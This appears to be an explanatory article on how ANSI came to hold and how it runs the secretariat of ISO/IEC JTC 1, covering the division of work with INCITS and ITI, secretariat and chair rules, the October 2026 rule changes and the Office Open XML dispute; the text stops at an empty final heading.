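# ANSI, INCITS and the Secretariat of ISO/IEC JTC 1

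## The organisations and how the United States came to hold the secretariat

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (Joint Technical Committee 1) is the committee in which two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly write standards for information technology. Its work covers subjects from character sets, programming languages and smart cards to artificial intelligence. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has run the secretariat, which handles the committee's administration, since ISO and IEC set the committee up in 1987. Before that, ANSI ran the secretariat of the older ISO committee from which most of JTC 1 came.

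### The organisations and their members

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, brings national standards organisations together to write standards in almost every field, but it leaves electrical and electronic matters to IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *The World of EDP Standards* (Hill and Walkowicz, 1976), a survey of computer standards bodies published by the US National Bureau of Standards, IEC dates from 1906 and ISO grew out of a London conference in October 1946 to which 25 countries sent delegates. Computing falls between the two organisations' fields, which is why JTC 1 exists. In a draft business plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023) describes itself as the place in both organisations for information technology standards "that are applicable across domains", rather than only in one domain such as banking.

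One organisation, called a national body, represents each country in JTC 1. AFNOR represents France, DIN represents Germany and ANSI represents the United States. Companies and individuals cannot join. National bodies that take an active part are participating members (P-members) and must vote. Observing members (O-members) may comment but have no vote. In 2025 JTC 1 had 49 P-members and 58 O-members. Certain outside organisations, such as the European computer manufacturers' association Ecma, also take part as liaisons. A firm that wants to shape a JTC 1 standard therefore usually has to work through a national body.

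JTC 1 itself mostly does management work. It starts projects, approves documents, and sets up or closes its own subgroups, as Hill (1992) explained in *Standards Update*. (This is John Hill of the computer company Unisys, not the Marjorie Hill of the 1976 survey.) Subcommittees and their working groups do the technical work. Each subcommittee covers one field and has its own secretariat and chair. For example, SC 22 covers programming languages and SC 42 covers artificial intelligence. There were 24 subcommittees in 2025.

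ANSI is the US member of ISO, and its affiliate, the US National Committee, is the US member of IEC. ANSI accredits other organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself. One of these, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), covers most of JTC 1's subject area. Despite its name, INCITS is an American committee. According to its *Overview*, it has more than 50 technical committees and other groups, with over 1,600 experts from hundreds of US organisations. It also forms the US position on JTC 1 matters, under a division of labour with ANSI described in a separate section. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that lobbies for technology companies, houses and staffs INCITS.

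### X3 and TC 97

The American secretariat seems to go back to a Swedish proposal. At an ISO meeting in early 1960, according to Hill and Walkowicz, Sweden recommended a new technical committee for information processing, and it was also suggested that the United States take the secretariat. In the United States, the heads of manufacturing companies met officials of the Business Equipment Manufacturers Association (BEMA), the trade association that is now ITI. They recommended a national organisation for computing standards. This led to a committee called X3, now INCITS, which was announced in September 1960 and held its first organisational meeting in February 1961. BEMA agreed to sponsor X3, which meant doing its administrative work.

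The new international committee was ISO Technical Committee 97, or TC 97. ISO/IEC JTC 1's own history reverses the cause and effect. It says that ISO created TC 97 in 1960 "partly in response to the proposed creation" of X3, then offered the secretariat to ANSI, which accepted. The page *JTC 1/SC 32*, on JTC 1's subcommittee for data management, gives X3 as the whole reason. Hill and Walkowicz give a second version in another chapter of the same survey, in which the need for TC 97 became evident only at a round table that ISO and IEC held in May 1961, and X3 served as the model.

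The first two versions can be reconciled if Sweden made its proposal early in 1960 and American industry planned X3 over the following months. Each committee would then have been partly a response to the other. The May 1961 version contradicts both of JTC 1's pages and Hill and Walkowicz's own chapter on X3, in which ISO was discussing the committee more than a year earlier. Perhaps the round table started TC 97's work and people later misremembered this as the committee's creation, but this is a guess.

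Accounts of how the secretariat was allocated differ, but all of them describe the United States as accepting it, and none describes an American bid.

The American Standards Association accepted the secretariat of TC 97. It became the United States of America Standards Institute on 24 August 1966, as its *USA Standard Vocabulary for Information Processing* (1966) records, and took the name ANSI later. *Survey of coded character representation*, an early article in a computing journal, lists the American Standards Association as the holder of TC 97's secretariat and X3 as the committee responsible for data processing standards in the United States. From the start, therefore, the national body held the international secretariat while a separate national committee did the technical work.

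Hill and Walkowicz add that the Americans accepted a second secretariat at the same time, that of TC 95, ISO's committee for office machines. This claim comes from the same doubtful passage about May 1961, so it may be wrong. If it is right, it shows that a country did not necessarily keep a secretariat it received at the start, because Italy held TC 95 by the mid-1970s.

The United States kept the secretariat of TC 97 as the committee grew. By the end of 1975, TC 97 had fourteen subcommittees. The United States ran the secretariats of five and France ran four, while Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom shared the other five. In 1981 TC 97 absorbed TC 95 because the distinction between computers and office machines had become less clear. Three years later, ISO rewrote TC 97's scope to include personal computers and office equipment, and sorted its subcommittees into three groups,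 each with a vice-chair.

### The merger of 1987

By then IEC had its own committees in the same field, TC 83 for information technology equipment and SC 47B for microprocessor systems. John Hill described the division from an industry perspective. IEC wrote standards for equipment and electrotechnical matters, ISO wrote standards for storage media and programming languages, and the two overlapped in the details. The result was "multiple, confusing processes" for what users saw as one technology.

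ISO and IEC had long had a way to deal with such conflicts. Hill and Walkowicz mention a joint committee for questions of overlap and duplication that lower levels could not settle. But this arrangement left the two organisations' separate sets of committees in place. John Hill credits Ed Lohse, of the American computer maker Burroughs, with starting work on a more thorough solution in the mid-1980s.

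ISO/IEC JTC 1 says in its history that, besides wanting to avoid duplication, ISO and IEC wanted their standards to work together. The largest project of the day, Open Systems Interconnection, made this pressing. It was an attempt to agree on common rules by which computers from different makers could communicate, and governments, large customers and manufacturers backed it. The new committee was also to write "base standards", general ones on which committees for particular industries such as banking or transport could build. The internet overtook Open Systems Interconnection within a few years, as JTC 1 acknowledges in its history, but the merged committee outlasted the project.

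In 1987 ISO and IEC merged TC 97 and TC 83 into JTC 1, the first technical committee they had run jointly. According to JTC 1, SC 47B joined a little later. Cooke (1989), in *An Update of U.S. Participation in International Standards Activities*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, simply lists all three as the committees that went into JTC 1. IEC kept some related work for itself. Cooke's lists for 1989 still include TC 74, an IEC committee on the safety of data processing equipment, whose secretariat the United States also held. Because ISO and IEC had different procedures, JTC 1 at first needed its own rulebook.

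Cooke says only that ISO and IEC established JTC 1 with the United States holding the secretariat, and that the United States had previously held the secretariat of TC 97. Neither he nor anyone else describes a decision to give it to ANSI. The United States most likely kept the role because JTC 1 had largely the same structure as TC 97, with a new name and some additions. Of the sixteen subcommittees that John Hill listed in 1992, twelve had numbers that TC 97 was already using in 1984, and three of his four headings for them match the three groups into which ISO had sorted TC 97. IEC's microprocessor group seems to have continued as one new subcommittee, SC 26, which had the same title. Since most of the committee carried on as before, it would have been easy to leave the administration where it was.

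No record has come to light of another country seeking the secretariat. JTC 1's history mentions no other candidate for 1960 or 1987. Hill and Walkowicz mention none for TC 97, and Cooke, John Hill and ANSI's article for the committee's 25th anniversary mention none for JTC 1. This is only weak evidence that there was no rival, because most of these writers are American and none of them set out to explain how ISO and IEC chose. Under the rules that Hill and Walkowicz describe, the ISO Council appointed the secretariats of technical committees, so its minutes would be the place to look for a contest over TC 97.

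### From X3 to INCITS, and from BEMA to ITI

The two American organisations appear under several names in older documents, and INCITS itself is inconsistent about when the names changed.

The *Overview* gives the committee's founding year as 1960, while INCITS's *History* starts in 1961. Both are defensible, since X3 was announced in September 1960 and first met in February 1961. The committee's staff once counted from the first meeting. McMillan (2001), who directed ITI's standards operations, invited a colleague to a dinner in November 2001 for the 40th anniversary.

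X3 kept its name for more than three decades. On 24 January 1997 it announced a new one, the National Committee for Information Technology Standards (NCITS), pronounced "Insights" according to INCITS's *Press Releases* (1997).

The *Overview* dates the committee's present name to 2001 and the *History* dates it to 2003, which is too late. The committee was still issuing announcements as NCITS in September 2001, and McMillan's letter of 5 November also uses that name. By mid-January 2002, Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *IT standards group changes name* (2002) had reported that the conversion would take place over the first half of the year. The releases from July 2002 onwards in INCITS's *Press Releases* (2002) all use the new name. This evidence is consistent with the name being approved in 2001 and introduced during 2002. Karen Higginbottom of Hewlett-Packard, who chaired the committee's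 executive board and later JTC 1 itself, said that the capital N in "InterNational" stood for an agenda of standards "with global relevance and reach".

BEMA, the trade association, had changed its name to the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association (CBEMA) by 1976, when Hill and Walkowicz use that name, and it later became ITI. The *History* names CBEMA as the sponsor in 1961, but it is using the later name. The *Overview* and the 1976 survey both have BEMA.

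### Who holds which role today

ANSI is the US national body in JTC 1 and also holds the committee's secretariat. A national body appoints a committee manager to do the secretariat's work. For JTC 1 this is Lisa Rajchel, a senior director at ANSI according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. ANSI was already naming her in the role in June 2012, when the title was still secretary. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed her as committee manager at the committee's plenary meeting in São Paulo in May 2026, with Sally Seitz, also of ANSI, in support.

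Philip Wennblom chaired that meeting, with Laura Lindsay as chair-elect. Wennblom came to the post from Intel in 2017, after four years as chair of INCITS. In announcing his appointment, ANSI (2017) described INCITS as the US Technical Advisory Group for JTC 1, the group that decides how the United States votes. INCITS still has that task, and its staff also run several of the subcommittee secretariats that the United States holds. ITI has no seat in JTC 1.

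## What a committee secretariat may and may not do

The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the common rulebook for ISO and IEC technical work, defines a committee's secretariat as a country's national body, rather than an office or a person (ISO/IEC, 2026). The national body takes on "the responsibility for providing technical and administrative services to a committee". The secretariat of JTC 1 is therefore ANSI, rather than its committee manager, Lisa Rajchel. ANSI may organise the work within the United States as it likes, but it remains responsible for the result.

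ISO's head office in Geneva is, confusingly, called the Central Secretariat, and IEC's is called the Secretariat. Their staff send out drafts for the formal international votes and publish the finished standards. They do not do a committee secretariat's work, even temporarily.

A national body can hold a secretariat only if it also intends to take an active part in the committee. ANSI therefore has two roles that are a little awkward to combine. As a P-member, it casts one vote for the United States, like every other P-member for its own country, but as secretariat it must act "in a purely international capacity".

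The chair is an individual, has no vote, and cannot serve as a country's delegate in the same committee. Clause 1.9 of the Directives, which covers secretariats, does not bar committee managers from doing so.

### The work, and the discretion in it

ANSI's procedures describe the role as "administrative and procedural support", and much of the work fits that description. The secretariat sends out the notice and draft agenda 16 weeks before a face-to-face meeting, posts the decisions within 48 hours and circulates the minutes within four weeks. It tracks projects against their target dates and advises the chair and project leaders on procedure. It must also report P-members that stop taking part or miss important votes. Those that do not respond satisfactorily to a reminder from the head office become observers.

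But the secretariat also has some influence over drafts. Once a working group has produced a text, the secretariat circulates it to the committee's members for comment, normally for eight weeks. It then has four weeks to compile the comments. After consulting the chair and the project leader, the committee manager proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised draft, or moving on to a vote by all national bodies. If two P-members object to either of the last two options, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting.

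The chair decides whether members have reached consensus, in consultation with the committee manager. Under the Directives, consensus requires that no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and even sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leadership judges who counts as an important part. Judging consensus is probably the largest discretion in the ordinary process, and the secretariat shares in it but does not make the final decision. The chair can also skip the round of comments, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader or the head of the working group.

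The secretariat may also propose new standards, but it cannot start work on them by itself. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree, and in a committee as large as JTC 1 at least five of those in favour must name experts to do the work. A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good.

### Votes and appeals

Before a draft can become a standard, the head office sends it to every national body, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if 40 P-members and 20 other countries vote, not counting abstentions, at least 27 of the P-members must vote in favour and no more than 15 of the 60 countries may vote against. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards,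 the text needs another vote.

As with new projects, a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with reasons, which for a draft must be technical comments. If it is unclear whether a comment is technical, the committee manager must contact the country concerned. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the technical management board, so the manager cannot reject a disputed vote alone.

A P-member that thinks a committee has broken the rules, or has acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment, has eight weeks to appeal. An appeal against a decision of JTC 1 goes to the technical management board and then to the governing board, whose decision is final. An appeal over the content of a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. An appeal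 against a subcommittee goes first to the secretariat of its parent committee. For JTC 1's subcommittees, that secretariat is ANSI, but JTC 1 itself decides the case.

The neutrality rule is harder to enforce than the voting rules. Clause 1.9 contains no penalty for breaking it. A country that suspected ANSI of favouring the United States would have to appeal against a particular action, or persuade the board that ANSI was persistently failing in its duties.

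### Why a country can keep a secretariat for decades

Most positions in a committee have a fixed term, but ISO and IEC have set none for a secretariat. A chair serves for up to six years, with extensions of up to three, and nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. Working group heads serve for up to three years at a time.

Clause 1.9 provides for a change of secretariat in two cases. The national body that holds the secretariat can give it up with at least 12 months' notice. If that body persistently fails to do the work, another national body or the head of ISO or IEC can ask the technical management board to review the allocation. For a subcommittee, the parent committee decides whether to move a neglected secretariat, by a majority of the P-members voting.

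A country that merely believes it could do better therefore has no procedure for challenging ANSI. The board has a general responsibility for reallocating secretariats, so it could perhaps act in other cases, but the Directives do not describe how.

Countries can compete for a vacant secretariat. In March 2026, Iran, Russia and Sweden all offered to run a subcommittee on automated mining systems, according to ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026). The board chose Sweden and gave no reasons in its resolution.

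Recent earlier rules do not seem to have required countries to reconfirm a secretariat either. The separate rules that ISO/IEC (2024) published for JTC 1 had the same two routes and no fixed term. The *ISO Secretariat Training Course* (2016) described the same arrangement, except that a country giving up a secretariat then had to give 15 months' notice. These sources do not cover the whole period since 1987, and older editions of JTC 1's rulebook may have been stricter. The board's internal working procedures, which ISO (2026) updated in May, also have a section on secretariats and might add a review that the Directives lack.

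The limit on chairs is firmer, though the board can make exceptions. According to ISO's *TMB 決議 2025* (2025), a bilingual edition of the board's resolutions, the board allowed ISO's committee on sustainable cities one extra year. The limit may be fairly new to JTC 1. In 2008 a group working on JTC 1's procedures proposed three-year terms for subcommittee chairs, which JTC 1 could renew with no stated maximum.

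### The chairs of JTC 1

The nine-year limit forces a change of chair, but the same secretariat nominates the successor. Karen Higginbottom's term ended in 2017 after nine years as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, so she must have started in about 2008. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2-6 October 2017, Vladivostok, Russia* (2017), a summary of that year's plenary meeting, records the appointment of Philip Wennblom, also from the United States, for three years. If his first term began in January 2018, he will reach the nine-year limit at the end of 2026.

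Laura Lindsay will follow him. At their November 2025 plenary, the members appointed her chair-elect for 2026 and chair for 2027–2029. The appointment still needed approval from the technical management boards of both ISO and IEC, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025). ISO's board appointed her on 7 January 2026, in a resolution that names ANSI as the nominating body.

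The rules did not require the members' decision in Chengdu, so members have had more say over the chair in practice than the rules guaranteed them. For a technical committee, the secretariat nominates the chair and the board approves the nomination. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat of JTC 1 "may inform" P-members of its candidate, but it does not have to ask them to vote.

Still, ANSI chooses the candidate. If Lindsay serves her full term, the American secretariat's nominees will have chaired JTC 1 for about 21 years in a row. It is unclear who held the post between 1987 and 2008, and from which countries, so this pattern may or may not go back to the beginning.

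### How SC 6 passed to South Korea

The United States can lose a secretariat, as it did with SC 6, the subcommittee for telecommunications and information exchange between systems. Jack Houldsworth, who attended SC 6 meetings from 1966, and Hyun Kook Kahng, who later chaired the subcommittee, recount its history in *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 6 Telecommunications and Information Exchange between Systems* (2025). The United States held the secretariat from the subcommittee's founding in 1964, when it was still part of TC 97, until South Korea took over in 2001. The two countries had arranged the handover by the Prague meeting of 2000.

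The chair of SC 6 changed hands with the secretariat. Under the American secretariat, five of the six chairs were American, including Ed Lohse, the early promoter of the 1987 merger, who served for more than 12 years. The sixth, Mario Ballabeni of Italy, filled in for a year after the first chair died suddenly in 1973. In 2001 Joon-Nyun Kim of South Korea replaced the American Jim Carlo. The three chairs since then, Dae-Young Kim, Kahng and Shin-Gak Kang, also appear to be Korean. Kahng stepped down at the end of 2024 after nine years, the maximum.

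Houldsworth and Kahng describe the United States as handing the secretariat over, and mention no complaint about its work or contest for the role. They do not explain why it wanted to leave. American interest had probably faded, since an American delegation came back to SC 6 in 2003 "after a period of absence". If so, the secretariat moved because the United States no longer wanted it enough to keep it. The JTC 1 secretariat might change hands in the same way, but the example gives no reason to think that another country could take it if ANSI wanted to keep it.

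### What changed in October 2026

Until 2026, JTC 1 had its own supplement to the Directives. ISO (2026) announced in a letter of 1 May that a single edition would replace this supplement, along with those of ISO and IEC, from 5 October. The rules on allocating and removing secretariats stayed largely the same, but the new edition resolves one contradiction by having the technical management board choose a subcommittee's secretariat when two or more countries apply. One clause of the 2024 rules already gave the board this choice, but another let JTC 1 itself choose the secretariat "in all cases".

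ISO now encourages, but does not require, secretariats to also consider candidates for chair from other countries. ISO says this will widen the pool of candidates and make international representation more balanced. The old rules did not forbid foreign chairs, as Ballabeni's year at SC 6 shows. Lindsay was appointed before the change, so the choice of her successor will be its first test in JTC 1.

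The chair and committee manager may also propose vice-chairs, whom two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. Vice-chairs could bring other countries into the leadership sooner, but they cannot take over the chair's responsibilities and are not guaranteed to become chair.

The larger procedural change concerns standards that already exist elsewhere. Under the old fast track, a P-member or a liaison organisation such as Ecma could submit a finished standard to JTC 1 for an international vote, skipping the usual drafting stages. Microsoft's document format Office Open XML took this route, and the next section covers the dispute over it. Approved outside organisations, such as industry consortia, had a similar route for their own specifications.

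If the vote on a fast-track standard produced substantial comments, JTC 1 normally held a meeting to resolve them. The secretariat set the date, at least ten weeks after distributing the comments, and appointed the person who ran the meeting. It could also decide that no meeting was necessary and leave the comments to the project editor. At the meeting, national bodies settled each comment by consensus or, failing that, by majority. The secretariat therefore had considerable control over whether and how the comments were discussed, but much less over the outcome.

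The adoption process in Annex F of the new Directives replaces both routes. It begins with a four-week vote on whether to consider the document, which requires approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting. The secretariat reports the result and adds observations on each comment, and the chair then decides whether to send the document to the main 12-week vote. If the document passes but has attracted technical comments, the chair reviews them with the secretariat and consults the head office. If the comments can wait for a later revision, the document goes straight to publication. If they require immediate changes, the process ends, unless the submitter agreed at the start that the document could move to ordinary development.

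The secretariat no longer controls the comment meeting, because the new process has no such meeting. It now assists the chair, who decides whether a comment is urgent. This role may matter more, since the chair's decision can determine whether the standard is published or dropped.

The secretariat has gained some smaller powers too. It now checks documents from approved outside organisations for conflicts with existing international standards, which the head offices used to do. It can also propose a document for adoption, though this adds little for ANSI, which could already do so as a P-member. The members seem to have gained the most, because just over a third of those voting can now stop a document before the main vote.

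More changes may follow. The boards of ISO and IEC had recently approved three more joint committees when, in January 2026, they revived a task force on such committees. They asked it to review how the existing joint committees work, develop a "balanced, equitable and joint approach", and report by the end of the year.

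## What ANSI delegates to INCITS and what it keeps

ANSI's own staff run the secretariat of JTC 1, while INCITS decides the US vote. Readers may easily assume that INCITS runs the secretariat too, because it has an office called the INCITS Secretariat and its staff run the secretariats of several JTC 1 subcommittees. INCITS (2021) also describes itself in its rulebook as "the U.S. National Body representative to JTC 1".

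The same rulebook gives the INCITS Secretariat and the "ANSI JTC 1 Secretariat" separate non-voting seats on the INCITS Executive Board, which settles US positions on JTC 1 matters. The people who run JTC 1 can therefore listen while American companies and agencies discuss a US position, but they cannot vote on it.

### Who runs which committee

Most of the confusion comes from the subcommittees, where ANSI and INCITS share the work. The table combines the secretariats that ANSI lists as American with the US Technical Advisory Groups (US TAGs) listed in INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups*.

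| Committee | Who runs the secretariat | US TAG |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 1 | ANSI | INCITS Executive Board |
| SC 37, biometrics | ANSI | INCITS/Biometrics |
| SC 42, artificial intelligence | ANSI | INCITS/Artificial Intelligence |
| SC 22, programming languages | INCITS | INCITS/Programming Languages |
| SC 32, data management | INCITS | INCITS/Data Management |
| SC 38, cloud computing | INCITS | INCITS/Cloud Computing |
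| SC 39, sustainability and data centres | INCITS | INCITS/IT and Data Center Sustainability |
| SC 31, automatic identification | Eddy Merrill, no affiliation given | AIM, an outside industry association |

ANSI's list is undated and parts of it are probably old, since it counts 22 subcommittees when there were 24 in 2025.

Bill Ash manages all four of the INCITS-run subcommittees. INCITS's *Contacts/Staff* also lists him among the seven people who support INCITS and the US TAG to JTC 1. So in these four fields, the same small office helps prepare the American position and administers an international committee that it must treat neutrally. For JTC 1 itself, and for artificial intelligence and biometrics, separate organisations do these two jobs.

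The division at the top is at least three decades old. *The Standards Process*, a set of slides by Emard from the early 1990s, shows ANSI as the secretariat of JTC 1 and the trade association that is now ITI as administrator of the US TAG. ANSI also ran four subcommittee secretariats at the time, none of which it holds today. The slides name an American, Mary Anne Lawler, as chair of JTC 1, so at least one chair before 2008 was also American.

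### ANSI's conditions for handing over a secretariat

The ANSI ISO Council, a body within ANSI, decides who administers each secretariat that the United States holds. Under ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025), a secretariat should by default go to ANSI itself or, failing that, to an outside organisation, while the administration of a US TAG should go to an outside organisation "wherever reasonably possible". The arrangement for JTC 1 follows both defaults, although it is much older than this edition of the rules.

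An outside organisation that wants to run a secretariat must be a member of ANSI and have the support of the industry concerned. It must either have experience of running a secretariat or accept ANSI as a mentor, and its staff must take ANSI's training. It must promise in writing to cover the costs for at least three years, including what ANSI spends on supervising it. It cannot pass the work to anyone else without ANSI's approval.

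If the organisation wants to stop, it must give ANSI 15 months' notice. ANSI in turn must give ISO and IEC at least 12 months' notice, which leaves it about three months to find a replacement or take over the work itself.

Delegating a secretariat also transfers some influence, because ANSI hands over the right to nominate the committee's chair along with the administration. The US TAG recommends American candidates whoever runs the secretariat, so for JTC 1, INCITS recommends and ANSI nominates. The next chair of JTC 1, Laura Lindsay of Microsoft, has led INCITS, as had the last two. INCITS's *EB*, an undated page on the Executive Board, names Lindsay as the board's chair.

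ANSI remains answerable to ISO for every American secretariat and supervises them all, including its own. Each secretariat must certify once a year that it has followed the rules, and must forward any formal complaint about its work to ANSI. The ANSI ISO Council can also order an audit at the secretariat's expense. INCITS therefore has an outside supervisor, but ANSI runs the JTC 1 secretariat itself, so it supervises its own work and receives the complaints about it. A country with a serious grievance would do better to use the international appeals process.

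INCITS has the opposite default. When a new JTC 1 subcommittee needs a secretariat and INCITS wants the United States to take it, the INCITS Executive Board must offer the work to INCITS staff first. This rule binds only INCITS, because the ANSI ISO Council makes the decision. ANSI can still end up with the secretariat, as it did with SC 42.

### Who pays

American organisations with an interest in JTC 1's work pay for its secretariat. When ANSI runs a secretariat, its procedures require "directly and materially interested parties" to commit to funding it for at least three years. The procedures do not name the parties that pay for JTC 1.

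INCITS's rules for new subcommittees are more specific. At least three INCITS members must form a steering committee and together pledge enough money to cover the secretariat's costs for three years. They may contribute unequal amounts, but each has one vote. In return, they choose the American candidate for chair of the subcommittee, subject to the Executive Board's approval. If the US TAG is also new, they choose its chair too. After two years, the Executive Board can move the cost into INCITS's general budget, in which case the steering committee dissolves at the end of the third year.

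*Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026) announces that NIST, the US government's standards agency, will buy a year's INCITS membership from December 2026. The package includes the steering committees for SC 38 and SC 42. ANSI runs the SC 42 secretariat, so INCITS members, including NIST, probably help to pay for a secretariat that INCITS does not run. The notice also covers voluntary contributions towards future JTC 1 meetings in the United States.

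ANSI also charges members based on how many secretariats they administer, according to its *Additional Assessment Fees*. An organisation that administers US TAGs pays a further $575 for each committee in which the United States is a P-member. Bodies with more than ten, which must include INCITS, have to ask ANSI about their fees.

The INCITS Executive Board needs a two-thirds vote to recommend that the United States acquire a subcommittee secretariat, but only a majority to recommend giving one up. This difference makes sense if the main worry is an unfunded commitment, and it fits how the United States gave up the SC 6 secretariat.

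### How INCITS decides the US vote

INCITS provides the US TAG for 18 of the 24 subcommittees. Outside bodies provide it for SC 25, SC 31 and SC 34, and three subcommittees have no US TAG. The Executive Board is the US TAG for JTC 1.

Most of the detailed work happens in technical committees. INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, which was known as INCITS/AI until January 2022 according to INCITS's *Groups*, handles everything from SC 42. When SC 42 circulates an early draft, this committee settles the American comments and vote by itself. When a draft reaches the formal vote of all countries, the process has more steps:

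1. ANSI receives the draft and passes it to the INCITS Secretariat, which sends it to the technical committee.
2. The technical committee recommends a position.
3. The Executive Board votes on the recommendation, at a meeting or in a 14-day ballot. If anyone votes no in a ballot, the board normally holds a meeting within days to try to resolve the objection.
4. The INCITS Secretariat sends the result to ANSI, which casts the vote.

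A US TAG may not send a US position directly to an international committee, so ANSI submits the vote after INCITS decides what it will be.

In both the technical committee and the Executive Board, a vote passes only if at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no are in favour and the yes votes are a majority of all voting members, present or not. On a board of 20, a result of 11 to 5 with four abstentions passes. Ten votes in favour and ten abstentions would fail, because ten is not a majority of 20. A divided or indifferent board can therefore leave the United States without a position.

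Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends, except the Defense Department, which may have up to four votes in a technical committee through separate branches such as the Army and Navy. On the Executive Board, a company and the subsidiaries it controls count as one organisation. Consultants can vote only if they declare that no existing member is paying for their participation.

Membership is open to organisations that the work directly affects, if they pay the fee and attend some meetings first. Only American parties, including the US branches of foreign companies, can vote on a US position. Technical committee members lose their vote if they keep missing meetings or ballots, but Executive Board members don't have to attend or vote. These details come from the 2021 rulebook, and some may have changed, since INCITS's *Announcements* invited comments on a revision until January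 2026.

If the United States votes for an international standard in INCITS's fields, and the standard does not conflict with an existing American one, INCITS automatically adopts it word for word as an American National Standard unless there is a reason not to. The technical committee may have 90 days to argue against adoption, but the process stops only if the Executive Board agrees. A company that persuades the United States to vote yes will therefore usually get an American standard as well.

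ANSI's secretariat also depends on the US TAG to JTC 1. Under ANSI's procedures, if a US TAG dissolves, the United States gives up its P-membership and any secretariat it holds in that committee. INCITS's rules allow its Executive Board to terminate the US TAG to JTC 1 by the two-thirds test. ANSI would presumably look for another organization to do INCITS's job first, but it could not keep the secretariat for long without one.

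### A national position formed inside a trade association

INCITS describes part of ITI's purpose as promoting "the global competitiveness of leading technology companies". It seems odd for such a body to house the process that decides US positions. ITI also has some practical power over INCITS, because it supplies the staff, owns the copyright in the standards INCITS develops, and holds the committees' bank accounts. An organisation that cannot afford the membership fee must apply for a waiver, which ITI's president decides in confidence. Even NIST has to buy its seat from ITI, which is the only seller.

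ITI provides the secretariat for INCITS, but its staff have no vote on the Executive Board, and an organisation need not belong to ITI to join INCITS. ANSI accredits INCITS on the condition that no single organisation or type of interest dominates, and can audit the process. Members who disagree with a decision can appeal, first within INCITS and then to ANSI.

These safeguards protect fairly well against the risk that ITI itself might steer the US vote, but less well against the risk that large technology companies will. For most standards, the usual test of balance is that no single category of member holds a majority. INCITS puts hardware makers, software makers and companies that make both into three separate categories, so producers could outnumber everyone else and still pass the test. INCITS also checks for dominance only if someone complains in writing. The undated page that lists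 Lindsay as chair of the Executive Board lists Anish Karmarkar of Amazon Web Services as vice-chair.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this matters in practice, because the list of member organisations is public but INCITS's documents on international positions are not, even when a committee has opened its other papers. Moving the process out of ITI might not help, since the same companies would still have the most experts and the most reason to pay. It would mainly remove the appearance of a conflict and the president's say over waivers.

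ANSI's own rules also leave the arrangement open to reasonable criticism. Under them, a US TAG helps American secretariats on request, including with "resolving comments" on drafts. The group that argues for the American position may therefore help the supposedly neutral secretariat deal with other countries' objections, although the international committee still has to accept the result.

### Office Open XML

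The dispute over Office Open XML in 2007 and 2008 was the hardest test of the division of responsibilities between ANSI and INCITS. Ecma adopted Microsoft's format in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1's fast track. ISO and IEC had published a standard for a rival format, OpenDocument, weeks earlier. IBM, one of OpenDocument's main supporters, and Microsoft both had seats on the INCITS Executive Board.

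Under the rules at the time, national bodies had 30 days to allege that a fast-track document contradicted an existing standard. The JTC 1 secretariat and the joint office of ISO and IEC then had to resolve the matter before voting could begin. About twenty national bodies responded by early February 2007, and many objected, particularly to the overlap with OpenDocument. Ecma replied in writing. After consulting the joint office, the secretariat went ahead with the five-month vote, which opened at the start of April. In effect, it left national bodies to weigh the alleged contradictions themselves when they voted.

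This arguably postponed the dispute instead of resolving it. But if the secretariat had stopped the document, it would have been deciding a technical and commercial argument before its members had voted on it. Either choice would have helped one group of American companies against another, so the decision is poor evidence that ANSI favoured its own country.

INCITS's technical committee for document formats could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to recommend approval, and the Executive Board's first ballot on approval also failed. After NIST, a government agency, supported approval, the board settled on approval with comments in late August, just before the deadline. Companies were closely divided over the American position, and NIST's support mattered to the outcome.

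The draft failed anyway. ISO announced in September 2007 that 53% of the P-members that voted had supported it, short of the required two-thirds, and that 26% of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008, national bodies dealt with Ecma's responses to more than a thousand comments, most of them in a single vote without discussion. Countries could then change their votes. The United States stayed in favour, and the draft passed with the support of 24 of the 32 P-members that voted (75%) and with 14% of all votes negative.

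Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, largely over how the Geneva meeting was run. The heads of ISO and IEC advised against taking the appeals further. To proceed, an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the two management boards, and in August 2008 ISO announced that none had received it. ISO and IEC published the standard that November.

The American vote did not decide the result in either round. In 2007 the United States voted yes and the draft failed. If it had switched to no in 2008, the draft would still have passed, with 23 of 32 P-members (72%) in favour. The secretariat's decision to open the vote mattered more because it kept the document under consideration, and INCITS had no formal part in that decision.

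Because the roles were separate, Microsoft and IBM could fight over the US vote inside INCITS without either controlling the secretariat. The separation did not reduce the secretariat's discretion, and it could not reassure countries that saw ANSI's name on both the secretariat and the American vote. The preliminary vote that members gained in October 2026 addresses that discretion more directly.

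## What the arrangement gives the United States

The claim that ANSI's secretariat gives the United States influence over IT standards depends on three premises:

1. Running the secretariat gives ANSI influence over how JTC 1 works.
2. That influence serves American interests.
3. JTC 1 adopts different standards as a result.

The evidence is weaker for the later items on the list. The rules give ANSI some discretion, but none of the main studies measures whether an American secretariat has changed a JTC 1 standard.

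### Influence over procedure

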